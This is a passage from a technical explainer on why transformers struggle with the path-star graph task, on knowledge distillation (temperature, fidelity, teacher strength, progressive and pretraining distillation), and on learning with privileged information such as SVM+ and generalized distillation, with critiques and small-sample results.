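In both accounts, the model learns to copy, and the first node alone is hard to learn from. The accounts differ on whether training has to stop the copying or only has to provide easier parts of the search. Teacherless training does both, so we can't tell from its success which one matters. The same is true of the binary trees, which prevent copying and also give the model shorter searches near the goal. Other experiments change one factor at a time.

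| | No practice at parts of the search | Practice at parts of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Copying possible | Original task: fails | Varied goals or arm lengths: often works on small graphs |
| Copying impossible | First node alone: fails | Teacherless training: works on some graphs |

This comparison favours Frydenlund's explanation. A model that predicts only the first node has no opportunity to copy, but it still fails to learn the task. Models do learn when the goal or arm length varies, even though they can still copy every node after the first. However, these results come from different models and datasets, and varying the task also adds new questions to the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation still accounts for why the original data are insufficient. Predicting the later nodes could have given the model easier practice, but it doesn't get that practice because it can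 copy them.

Practice at parts of the search doesn't seem to be necessary either. Frydenlund also tried listing each arm's edges in order from the start outwards, while still mixing the arms together. This order allows copying and adds no easier searches, yet every run succeeded with two, three or four arms of five nodes. With seven nodes per arm, every run succeeded with two arms but none with four. A decoder-only model can pass information only forwards through the list, so with shuffled edges it has to learn different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first. That is a further difficulty, which neither copying nor the lack of easier searches explains.

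The accounts also differ on how widely the problem applies. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on stories could learn to write a resolution from the backstory it has just read, without learning to plan the backstory. They found a milder effect in three-digit addition, where teacherless training needed fewer steps than standard training. Frydenlund expects little effect on more complex tasks, since small changes made the path-star task learnable.

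Thankaraj and colleagues tested their insertions on short, simple stories, with GPT-4 as the judge. When neither model was given a goal, GPT-4 preferred the stories from the model trained with insertions over those from a normally trained model in only 40 percent of comparisons. This is no evidence that the insertions improved unprompted planning, but stories this simple may need little planning.

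## Distillation: what a student learns from a teacher's outputs

Most remedies for the path-star task change what the model has to predict. Distillation also changes the target, from a single correct answer to the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer, though the student usually learns from the correct answer too. If the teacher reads only the input x, its output is a derived annotation used as an extra target. (In generalized distillation and privileged self-distillation, the teacher also reads something the student can't.)

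### The loss and the temperature

A network first gives each answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the teacher's logits vᵢ into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

At a temperature T of 1, these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. If pᵢ is the student's probability for answer i at the same temperature, the loss is

L = −(1 − α) log p(y | x) − α T² Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

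The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct answer y, at a temperature of 1, and α sets the weight on matching the teacher. Raising T shrinks the second term's gradient by a factor of about T², so the term is multiplied by T² to offset this. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced this method, building on work by Caruana and others that compressed a group of models into one.

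In the earlier chess game, White's bishop moves from f1 to b5, so the hard label is b5. Suppose a teacher assigns probability to six landing squares.

| Landing square | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b5 | 8 | 83.8% | 38.6% |
| c4 | 6 | 11.3% | 23.4% |
| e2 | 5 | 4.2% | 18.2% |
| d3 | 3 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| a6 | 1 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| g3 | −4 | 0.0005% | 1.9% |

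The teacher ranks all five squares the bishop can reach higher than g3, which only a knight could reach. One example therefore carries information about the piece on f1 that the student would otherwise have to gather from many games. At temperature T = 1, d3 and a6 barely affect the loss, but at T = 4 the teacher gives them a combined 18 percent of the probability.

Soft probabilities can help even when only one answer is right, because they can reflect that one handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3 and another slightly like a 7. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on 10,000 test images of digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The smaller network had no other regularization, so part of the gain may come from reduced overfitting.

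The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test images of a 3, mainly because it had learned too low a starting score for that class. When they raised this score to the value that worked best on the test set, the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s. It had learned most of what it needed to recognise a 3 from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

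### Same answers, same generalization, same procedure

A student can resemble its teacher in several ways:

- It gives the same answers if its predictions agree with the teacher's, including the teacher's mistakes. Researchers call this fidelity.
- It generalizes as well as the teacher if it is about as accurate on new inputs, even if it makes different mistakes.
- It uses the same internal procedure if it reaches its answers through the same steps.

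Two models that are each 80 percent accurate agree on only 60 percent of inputs if their mistakes never overlap. Even models that always agree may work differently. For example, one could find parity by counting and another by tracking states.

To match its teacher, a student therefore needs to learn the teacher's computation only if it can't find an easier function that gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs. Soft probabilities rule out some of the easier functions, but a student can improve without matching its teacher closely.

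### Students that improve without matching

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity and accuracy separately. In an easy case, they trained a small network on 200 images of digits, then used far more images to distill it into a network with the same architecture. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of test images.

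The result was different for ResNet-56, a larger image network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Even with many extra synthetic images, the student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on less than 80 percent of test images. With few extra images, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it failed to match the teacher. Adding more images raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy.

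Fidelity mattered more when the teacher was better than any single student. When the teacher was a group of three networks, students' agreement with it and their accuracy rose together. With a group of five, the best of many ways of varying the training images gave 86 percent agreement. Students trained to match a different teacher often agreed with this group nearly as well. Much of the agreement therefore came from the student and the group both being right.

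Stanton and colleagues traced the problem largely to optimization. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-20, to match an identical teacher, so a perfect solution existed. Starting from random weights, the student matched the teacher on only 79 percent of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. It reached nearly 100 percent agreement when its weights started at least 37.5 percent of the way from random values to the teacher's, but not when they started 25 percent of the way.

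The teacher's and student's activations were also similar, scoring between 0.89 and 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 at three stages of the network. Yet the two models gave different answers on 23 percent of test images. High overall similarity between activations is therefore weak evidence that two models use the same procedure.

Language models show a similar separation. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama models and tested them on 19 tasks. The smallest Qwen student improved by 10.4 percent on mathematics over ordinary fine-tuning. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, students' performance had a correlation of only 0.01 with how similar their written steps were to the teacher's. The similarity score measured shared wording, so it could be low even when the reasoning was the same.

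### Teachers too strong for their students

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a more accurate student. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained ResNet18, a small image network, on the ImageNet dataset. Its error was 30.24 percent without a teacher. The table shows its error when distillation continued throughout training and when distillation stopped early and the student finished training on the labels alone.

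| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error, full distillation | Student's error, distillation stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Stopping distillation early made every teacher useful, but the strongest was still the least useful. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, distilling the largest network into a medium one and then into the small one worked no better than distilling the largest directly into the small one. A higher temperature did not remove the problem either, so strong teachers' overconfidence alone does not explain it.

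Cho and Hariharan attributed the problem to a capacity gap: a small student cannot represent what a large teacher has learned. Their evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images on which student and teacher disagreed rose from 6.3 to 7.0 percent as the teachers in one family got larger. On training images, the share was 1.7 percent for both the smallest and the largest teacher, so the student fitted them equally well. Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity when student and teacher had the same architecture, which a difference in capacity can't explain.

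Stopping the teacher's training early worked better. One CIFAR-10 student had an error of 8.75 percent without a teacher and 8.76 percent with a fully trained DenseNet teacher. When the same type of teacher was trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 200, the student's error fell to 8.02 percent, although the teacher's error rose from 4.27 to 5.44 percent. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, where the best of five stopping points was 80 passes out of 200. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that networks learn the broad shape of a function first, so a teacher stopped early gives the student a simpler version to learn.

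### What a half-trained teacher reveals

In progressive distillation, the student learns from a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during its training. To study why this helps, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, 2024) used sparse parity, a task in which the answer is the product of k inputs hidden among d.

For example, let d = 3 and k = 2, and let the answer be x₁x₂, so x₃ is irrelevant. Suppose a half-trained teacher outputs +1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, which is correct for three of their four possible combinations.

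| x₁ | x₂ | Finished teacher | Half-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The correlation between x₁ and a teacher's output is the average of their product. For the finished teacher, it is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0. For the half-trained teacher, it is (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The results for x₂ are the same, and x₃ has zero correlation with either teacher's output. So a student that examines one input at a time can't learn from the finished teacher which inputs matter. It can learn this from the half-trained teacher, whose mistake in the last row makes the output correlate with x₁ and x₂.

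This clue helps far more when 6 of 100 inputs matter, because there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden units on this task. Its accuracy stayed flat for millions of steps and then rose sharply. During the rise, its output correlated much more strongly with the six relevant inputs than with the others, and these correlations faded as training continued.

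Students with only 100 hidden units then learned from one teacher checkpoint for a million steps before switching to the finished teacher. They reached 100 percent accuracy when the checkpoint came from the middle of the rise, at 10.2 million steps, but not when it came from the beginning or end. The researchers set the temperature close to zero, which made the targets almost hard labels. The benefit therefore came from the half-trained teacher's choice of answers, including wrong ones, rather than from soft probabilities.

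Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that the right checkpoint helps in a simplified form of training. With that checkpoint, the student can identify the relevant inputs after a number of examples proportional to k² log m, where m is the student's width. Finding them from correct labels takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples, or 10 billion for this task. The outputs of a finished teacher with a small error ε may still contain a weak signal about these inputs, but detecting it takes at least on the order of 1/ε² examples. The proof assumes large batches, while the experiments used one example at a time.

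The small student could represent the answer, since it eventually learned it. In this task, the teacher and student therefore differ in how easily they find the relevant inputs. Intermediate labels remove the same difficulty in the parity task of Wies and colleagues, but here the labels come from the teacher's incomplete learning.

Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language. They trained models to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and books. The teacher relied most heavily on nearby words partway through training, and learning from checkpoints starting at that point helped a smaller student become more accurate. In an artificial grammar, progressive distillation also made sentence structure easier for a probe to recover from the student's activations, which is evidence that the student's internal features changed as well as its answers.

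### Distillation in language-model pretraining

Developers now use distillation in pretraining, where the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of text. They then used each teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The table gives the student's percentage improvement over ordinary pretraining for some of these teachers. "Familiar text" comes from the same source as the training data, and results for "other text" are averaged over 11 collections, including code, mathematics and legal documents.

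| Teacher's parameters / training tokens | Perplexity, familiar text | Perplexity, other text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion / 50 billion | −0.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion / 50 billion | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion / 300 billion | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 8 billion / 30 billion | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 8 billion / 300 billion | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student still helped, and even a smaller one improved results on other text. The strongest teacher, in the last row, raised benchmark accuracy less than the teacher that matched the student. Weak teachers helped only with a low α, which keeps most of the weight on the real next token.

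Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best one separately for each measure. This favours distillation over the single baseline, so some of the smallest gains may be due to chance. The larger gains still show that a student can generalize better even when its teacher is not superior. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) likewise finds that self-distillation can improve on carefully regularized pretraining when training text is limited.

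A teacher trained on more text than its student can also pass on some of what it learned from that text. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, removed this advantage by training an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 1-billion-parameter students on the same trillion tokens. The distilled student still generally did better on standard language tasks than the student trained without distillation.

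Goyal and colleagues also tested in-context learning, the ability to use information given in the prompt. The distilled student did better than the ordinary student when it had less training text than its teacher, but this advantage shrank as the amount of text grew. At a trillion tokens, the distilled student did worse at finding a few facts in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicted common knowledge, but not at answering ordinary questions about a passage. These results support the claim that distillation impairs finding and copying specific information when teacher and student have seen the same data, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that distillation impairs in-context learning.

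Their explanation is based on the number of plausible continuations. After "I work at", the training text gives one continuation, such as "hospital", while the teacher also assigns probability to "gym" and "restaurant". In a simplified model where each token depends only on the one before it, learning the probabilities of p possible next tokens to within an error of ε takes about p/ε² observations, or about 1,000 for p = 10 and ε = 0.1. A perfect teacher would supply all ten probabilities the first time the preceding token appears.

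When the correct next word is copied from earlier in the text, the hard label already contains everything a perfect teacher could provide, and an imperfect teacher adds noise by giving some probability to wrong words. In the simplified model, this noise slowed the learning of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Goyal and colleagues then dropped the distillation loss for the 15 percent of tokens on which the teacher was most certain. This recovered part of the lost performance on both tests, which supports their explanation. Dropping the distillation loss for 30 percent of tokens brought no further gain and harmed performance on standard tasks.

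When the input fully determines the answer, what distillation adds depends on the teacher's errors. For handwritten digits, the small probabilities the teacher gives to wrong digits reflect real similarities between shapes. In sparse parity, a half-trained teacher's errors indicate which inputs are relevant, but in copying, the errors are mostly noise.

Distillation also helped when a model had several attempts at each problem. On GSM8K, a distilled student and an ordinary one were about equally accurate with one attempt, but with 16 attempts the distilled student solved 27 percent of problems and the ordinary one 23 percent. The teacher was trained on more data than the student, though the advantage with 16 attempts also appeared when teacher and student were trained on the same data. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on the first attempt and still differ in the range of solutions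 they produce.

### Do reasoning traces build new components?

Developers also distil models by fine-tuning them on a teacher's written reasoning. This gives the student a sequence of steps to imitate, but not the teacher's probabilities. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) estimated which attention heads contributed to the output of Qwen models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text.

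About two-thirds of the heads that contributed before distillation still contributed afterwards, and so did a substantial number of new ones. When the researchers themselves fine-tuned a model on reasoning traces, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 training steps, and most persisted. Reinforcement learning instead activated a few heads at a time and later dropped many of them.

A "new" head here is an existing head that started to contribute. The comparison used different text for each model, because each test began with the model's own style of answer. Some of the new heads may therefore reflect the wording of reasoning traces rather than a new way of solving problems.

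Park and colleagues tested whether the heads mattered by switching off about five to ten at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in three mathematics competitions.

| Distilled model and heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 billion, new heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| 1.5 billion, heads from the original model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 |
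| 7 billion parameters, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 billion, new heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| 7 billion, heads from the original model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |

Switching off the new heads lowered the smaller model's scores on all three tests but raised the larger model's scores on both AIME tests. Each AIME has 30 problems, so on the 2024 test the smaller model solved one fewer problem and the larger model solved four more. These results show that distillation changes which heads contribute, but not that the new heads are generally necessary for reasoning.

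These results also do not show that the student acquired its teacher's procedure, because Park and colleagues did not examine DeepSeek-R1's attention heads. Testing this would require finding an intermediate quantity in both models, changing it in each, and checking whether their later steps and answers change in the same way.

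## Privileged information: what the theory promises and what tests find

A teacher can also read something that its student can't. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) proposed a general approach to such cases, called learning using privileged information. The idea comes from human teaching, where teachers explain answers as well as giving them.

*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives two medical examples. In the first, a model has to predict the outcome of an operation before it takes place. The records of past patients used for training also describe complications during and after surgery, which are outside information. In the second, a model has to detect cancer in an image of tissue, and each training image comes with a pathologist's description. If the pathologist saw only the image, the description is a derived annotation.

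The theory promises that such annotations can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs. Whether they do so in practice is disputed.

### Slack and SVM+

The original method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM gives each input a score, w·x + b, and predicts y = +1 or y = −1 from its sign. Training aims for y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 on every example. The slack ξ is the amount by which an example falls short:

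ξ = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

An example with y = +1 has a slack of 0 if its score is 2, 0.6 if its score is 0.4, and 2 if its score is −1. A slack above 1 means the SVM misclassifies the example. Training minimises ½‖w‖² + CΣξᵢ, where C sets the penalty on slack.

SVM+ assumes that the annotation can predict the slack, so it replaces each ξᵢ with u·aᵢ + c. It then minimises

½(‖w‖² + γ‖u‖²) + CΣ(u·aᵢ + c)

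subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (u·aᵢ + c) and u·aᵢ + c ≥ 0, where γ sets the penalty on u. Training finds w, b, u and c together. The finished classifier keeps only w and b, so it never reads the annotation.

*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) gives two examples of the effect. If the annotation predicts a slack of 10, the constraint becomes y(w·x + b) ≥ −9, which almost any classifier satisfies. If it predicts a slack of 0, the constraint is the usual y(w·x + b) ≥ 1. SVM+ therefore learns mainly from the examples that the annotation marks as easy and largely ignores the hard ones.

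An ordinary SVM can do the same if each example has its own weight. Lapin (2013), in another paper titled *Learning Using Privileged Information*, relates the two methods and finds that a weighted SVM can outperform SVM+ when its weights are learned from a large validation set.

### Why knowing the slack speeds up learning

The promised speed-up comes from noise-free problems needing fewer examples than noisy ones. Suppose one rule is always right and another is wrong 1 percent of the time. After 300 examples, there is only a 5 percent chance that the worse rule has made no mistake. Suppose instead that the two rules are wrong 30 and 31 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Choosing the better one with the same confidence takes about 11,000 examples, because in smaller samples the worse rule can easily make fewer mistakes by chance.

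The general bounds depend on the VC dimension h of a class of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. With n training examples, the bound on the error is of order h/n if some rule in the class fits the training data perfectly. Otherwise, the learned rule's error can exceed its training error by an amount of order √(h/n). Vapnik and Izmailov compare 320 examples at the first rate with 100,000 at the second, because 1/320 is about 1/√100,000.

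Suppose an oracle supplied the slack of every training example under the best rule in the class. Training could then allow errors on the examples that this rule gets wrong. The best rule makes no mistakes on the rest, so any rule that makes even one mistake there can be ruled out. Vapnik and Izmailov state that, in this case, the learned rule's error is at most the best rule's error plus a term of order h/n.

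A real teacher doesn't know the slacks, so SVM+ has to estimate them from the annotation. The faster rate then requires two conditions:

- The functions that predict slack from the annotation must have a low VC dimension h*, because the bound now contains a term of order (h + h*)/n.
- The estimated slack function must approach the best one faster than 1/√n.

In standard situations the slack function improves only at the rate 1/√n, so the second condition is strong. Vapnik and Izmailov say that a good teacher chooses annotations that meet it, but they do not prove that useful annotations do.

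They propose a second use of the annotation, called knowledge transfer. A model first learns to predict the answer from the annotation alone. The method then breaks this model's rule into a few simple functions of the annotation, trains a predictor of each function from x, and combines the predictions, so parts of the annotation become extra targets. This requires that the rule learned from the annotation be more accurate than the rule learned from x, and that the simple functions be predictable from x.

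### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, replaced these SVM methods with a procedure that works for any type of model. It has two stages:

1. Train a teacher f to predict y from the annotation a. Convert its scores into soft labels at temperature T, q = softmax(f(a)/T).
2. Train a student that reads only x with the distillation loss, −(1 − α) log p(y | x) − αΣqᵢ log pᵢ.

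If a is the same as x, this is essentially ordinary distillation.

Their argument for why it works adds the teacher's error to the student's error in learning from the teacher. Let S and R be the capacities of the student and teacher, and n the number of examples. A student that learns alone has an error of order S/√n. The teacher's error is of order R/n, because the annotation makes its task easy, and the student's error in learning from the teacher is of order S/n^β. (Each error also includes a part that more examples can't remove.) With S = 50, R = 5 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, learning alone gives 0.5. Learning from the teacher gives 0.0055 if β = 1, but 0.5005 if β = ½. So the benefit depends on β being above ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect this to be common because soft labels carry more information than hard ones, but they do not prove it.

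They tested the method on four simulations with 50 inputs and 200 training examples. The student learned only from the soft labels. The last column of the table gives the approximate accuracy of the best possible classifier that reads only x, calculated from each simulation's definition.

| Annotation | Does x determine it? | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled student | Best possible from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
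| Position relative to the true boundary between classes | Yes | 96% | 88% | 95% | 95.5% |
| The three inputs that matter, the same three in every example | Yes | 98% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| The inputs without their noise | No | 90% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| The three inputs that matter, chosen at random for each example | No | 96% | 55% | 56% | 58% |

Distillation helped in the two simulations with derived annotations and made no significant difference in the two with outside information, where most of the teacher's advantage comes from facts that the student cannot infer from x.

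The top row also shows how an annotation can help without adding information about the answer. The true boundary depends on 50 unknown weights. A hard label gives only the side of the boundary an example is on, and noise makes some labels wrong. The annotation gives the exact weighted sum of the inputs. Each example is then an equation in the 50 weights, so 50 examples are enough to find them all.

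In the second row, the labels contain no errors and a linear rule fits them perfectly. The student already learns at the fast 1/n rate on its own, so a change of rate can't explain the gain. The annotation helps because it leaves the teacher with only three weights to learn, and the teacher's soft labels make it easy for the student to rule out the other 47 inputs.

### Limits in the worst case

Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, introduced a more general method called Privileged ERM. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the rule with the fewest training errors. Privileged ERM also chooses a function of the annotation, φ(a), that equals 1 for examples to ignore and 0 for the others. In its simplest form, the method minimises the number of examples that are either ignored or misclassified.

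Ignoring an example counts as much as misclassifying it, so this total can never be lower than the number of errors that ordinary ERM makes. Any guaranteed improvement must come from a smaller gap between training error and true error. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, studied when that is possible.

They first corrected a mistake in the earlier theory. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is d + d*, where d is the VC dimension of the rules that read x and d* is that of the rules that read the annotation. Here is a counterexample with three training examples. Suppose the rules that read x can produce the patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, where 1 marks an error, and the rules that read the annotation can produce 000, 001, 010 and 101, where 1 marks an ignored example. Neither set covers all four possible patterns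 on any pair of examples, so each has a VC dimension of 1. Combining a pattern from each set can produce all eight patterns on the three examples (110 and 001 give 111, for instance), so the combined dimension is 3, not 2.

With the corrected dimension, the bound for Privileged ERM can be better than the bound for ordinary ERM only if d* is at most about 2.25d. With high-resolution scans that accompany low-resolution ones, d* could easily exceed this limit. Sharoni and Sabato's condition for an improvement never holds if some rule based on x already fits the training data perfectly.

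These are worst-case results for one method, so a high-capacity annotation may still help on a particular problem. The analysis also assumes that training finds the rule with the fewest errors. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information could make that rule easier to find, but they leave this for future work.

### Measuring what an annotation could add

In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate an annotation's value from the training data without committing to a particular method. They distinguish the annotation's potential, which is the advantage of a model that always has it, from its realization, which is the part of that advantage that remains after the annotation is removed.

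PAC-Bayesian theory starts from a prior, a weighting of possible predictors chosen before seeing the data. Its bounds combine a model's training error with a penalty for moving away from the prior. For a predictor with training error r, Bokov and colleagues calculate e^(−λr), where λ sets how much errors count. They then average this quantity over the prior, calling the average Z for predictors that read only x and Z* for those that also read the annotation. They measure potential as log Z* − log Z.

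Suppose the prior gives equal weight to two rules and λ = 10. Without the annotation, the rules have errors of 30 and 50 percent, so Z = (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵)/2 ≈ 0.028. If the annotation reduces the better rule's error to 10 percent, Z* = (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵)/2 ≈ 0.187, and the measure is about 1.9. A positive value means that the model with the annotation has a tighter upper bound on its error, but not necessarily a lower error.

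The paper's treatment of realization is less useful, because the condition it gives can never hold. The condition requires a model that loses the annotation to have a tighter bound than one that never had it. But the paper also proves that the idealised model trained without the annotation has the lowest such bound of any weighting of predictors that read only x, and the model that loses its annotation is one of those weightings. So evidence of realization has to come from experiments.

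In one experiment, Bokov and colleagues estimated the shapes of two overlapping clusters from eight points. The annotation was the cluster each point came from. The researchers varied the overlap and averaged over 14 datasets at each setting. The measure correlated at 0.911 with the improvement in the model's fit to test points.

The measure here is the log probability the model assigns to the cluster labels given only the points. It is at most zero, and it is closer to zero when the labels are easier to infer. So the labels helped most when the points nearly determined them.

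In another experiment, a model had to learn a circular boundary from 50 points, and some labels near the boundary were wrong. The annotation was a noisy measurement of each point's distance from the boundary, which the model could use to give less weight to unreliable labels. As the measurement became noisier, the measure and the gain in accuracy both fell to about zero. The losses in these experiments are unbounded, so the paper's bounds don't strictly apply, and it uses the measure only as a diagnostic. Z may also be difficult to calculate for large models.

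### The case against

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue that there is no solid evidence that these methods work in realistic conditions. They first used more training examples to repeat the simulation in which the annotation gives each example's position relative to the true boundary.

| Training examples | Student alone | Distilled student |
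|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Provodin and colleagues then looked for other explanations of published gains. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also trained a teacher on full-size images of handwritten digits and a student on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, stopping after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer, the student's advantage disappeared. The original comparison also left out the teacher's own 50 training passes.

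In an experiment with a robot arm, the student's error fell as the teacher's outputs approached zero. This suggests that the teacher helped by pulling the student towards small predictions, not by passing on knowledge.

Provodin and colleagues also repeated the sine-curve test of TRAM, the method with two output heads that is meant to explain away wrong labels. They replaced the flag that marked wrong labels with a constant zero, and TRAM did just as well. An ordinary network also matched TRAM after enough training. In this test, the benefit came from TRAM's design, which sped up training, and not from the flag.

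That explanation can't account for all of TRAM's results, because TRAM's accuracy varied widely when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues changed only the content of the privileged information.

Finally, Provodin and colleagues tried both methods on four real datasets, using small neural networks and averaging the results over ten runs. The annotations were a shopper's clicks and additions to the basket, facts about a patient such as age and income, and selected measurements of asteroids and of people's health. The scores for purchases and heart disease measure how well a model ranks cases, from 0 for random to 100 for perfect. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

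| Task | No annotation | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher with the annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy? | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Does a person have heart disease? | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Is an asteroid hazardous? | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Does a person smoke or drink? | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teachers' scores show that the annotations were informative, but the students gained nothing from them. This is less surprising if the annotations were mostly outside information, as a shopper's later clicks are. Provodin and colleagues show why in a linear model where the annotation is independent of x. Suppose x has 50 inputs, the annotation has 10, there are 200 examples, and the annotation and the noise each add a variance of 1 to the answer. The student's expected squared error in its weights is 0.67 without distillation and 0.70 with it.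 The teacher's predictions include the annotation's effect, which acts as noise for a student that reads only x, and the teacher adds its own estimation errors.

### Small samples

The best reply to this critique is that the theory predicts help mainly when examples are scarce. The three datasets for which Provodin and colleagues give a size contain about 90,000, 260,000 and 900,000 examples, so annotations may have had little room to improve the results. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had already reported that the benefit on handwritten digits shrank with more data. In the table above, distillation with 200 examples matches ordinary training with 2,000, which would be valuable if labels were expensive.

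Other studies do find gains with small samples. Sharmanska and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of animals apart, using 100 images of each. The annotation listed attributes of the animals, such as colour and body parts. Another model had estimated these attributes from the images, so they were close to derived annotations. SVM+ beat an ordinary SVM on 27 of 45 pairs, but its average gain across all 45 was less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers' own method, which learns from the annotation how confidently to classify each example, gained about 0.35 points.

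Bounding boxes helped more. Each classifier learned to recognise one kind of snake from 320 images, and the annotation described the part of the image that contained the snake. SVM+ did better on 14 of 17 kinds and gained about 1.3 points on average across all 17. In a similar test with rugby balls, accuracy rose from 76.1 to 82.9 percent, even though a classifier given only the contents of the boxes scored 71.1 percent. SVM+ can therefore help even when classifying from the annotation alone is less accurate than classifying from the input. Repeating the test with a constant or random annotation would show how much of the gain came from the boxes.

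In *Ordering as privileged information*, Vacek (2018) used annotations that rank the training examples, for instance by how confident a person would be about each one. The method trains an SVM whose scores also have to follow this ranking. One task was to predict whether a time series would rise or fall, and the annotation was the size of the change. With 50 training examples, the error fell from 11.7 to 4.5 percent. For handwritten digits, the annotation was people's confidence in each label, and the error with 80 examples fell only from 9.3 to 8.9 percent. Vacek describes only the time-series results as strongly significant.

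Using a similar time series, Vacek could not reproduce Vashist and Vapnik's results with either SVM or SVM+, and suspects that the two series had different settings. Vashist and Vapnik had reported only a modest improvement with 100 training examples, from an error of 5.2 percent without SVM+ to 4.8 percent with it. They had also used 500 further labelled examples to choose the methods' settings. Someone with only 600 labelled examples could train on most of them instead. Vacek notes that many studies of privileged information rely on validation sets of this kind.

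Small samples don't guarantee a benefit either. Lopez-Paz and colleagues found that, with 300 labelled colour photographs, distillation from a teacher that saw clean images did not improve a student that saw noisy ones. The student improved only when the teacher also labelled the other images in a training set of 50,000.

### What this means for derived annotations

Vapnik and Izmailov point out that when all the information originates in x, as it does with a derived annotation, a rule that reads the annotation can't beat the best possible rule that reads x. With enough examples and successful training, a model that never saw the annotation should therefore do as well as one trained with it. The annotation can help only by reducing the number of examples needed or by making optimization easier.

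The chess results fit this account, since occasional piece letters made many more predictions legal when there were few training games, but not when there were many.

The part of the theory based on slack is of little use in such cases, because predicting the slack helps when labels are wrong or when the model can't represent the right answer. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, so a model that can represent the rules could make no errors, and its bound would already shrink at the faster rate. Capacity limits are also not the obstacle here. A rule that reads only one of six piece letters has a VC dimension of at most 6, while a paragraph of explanation could have a much higher one.

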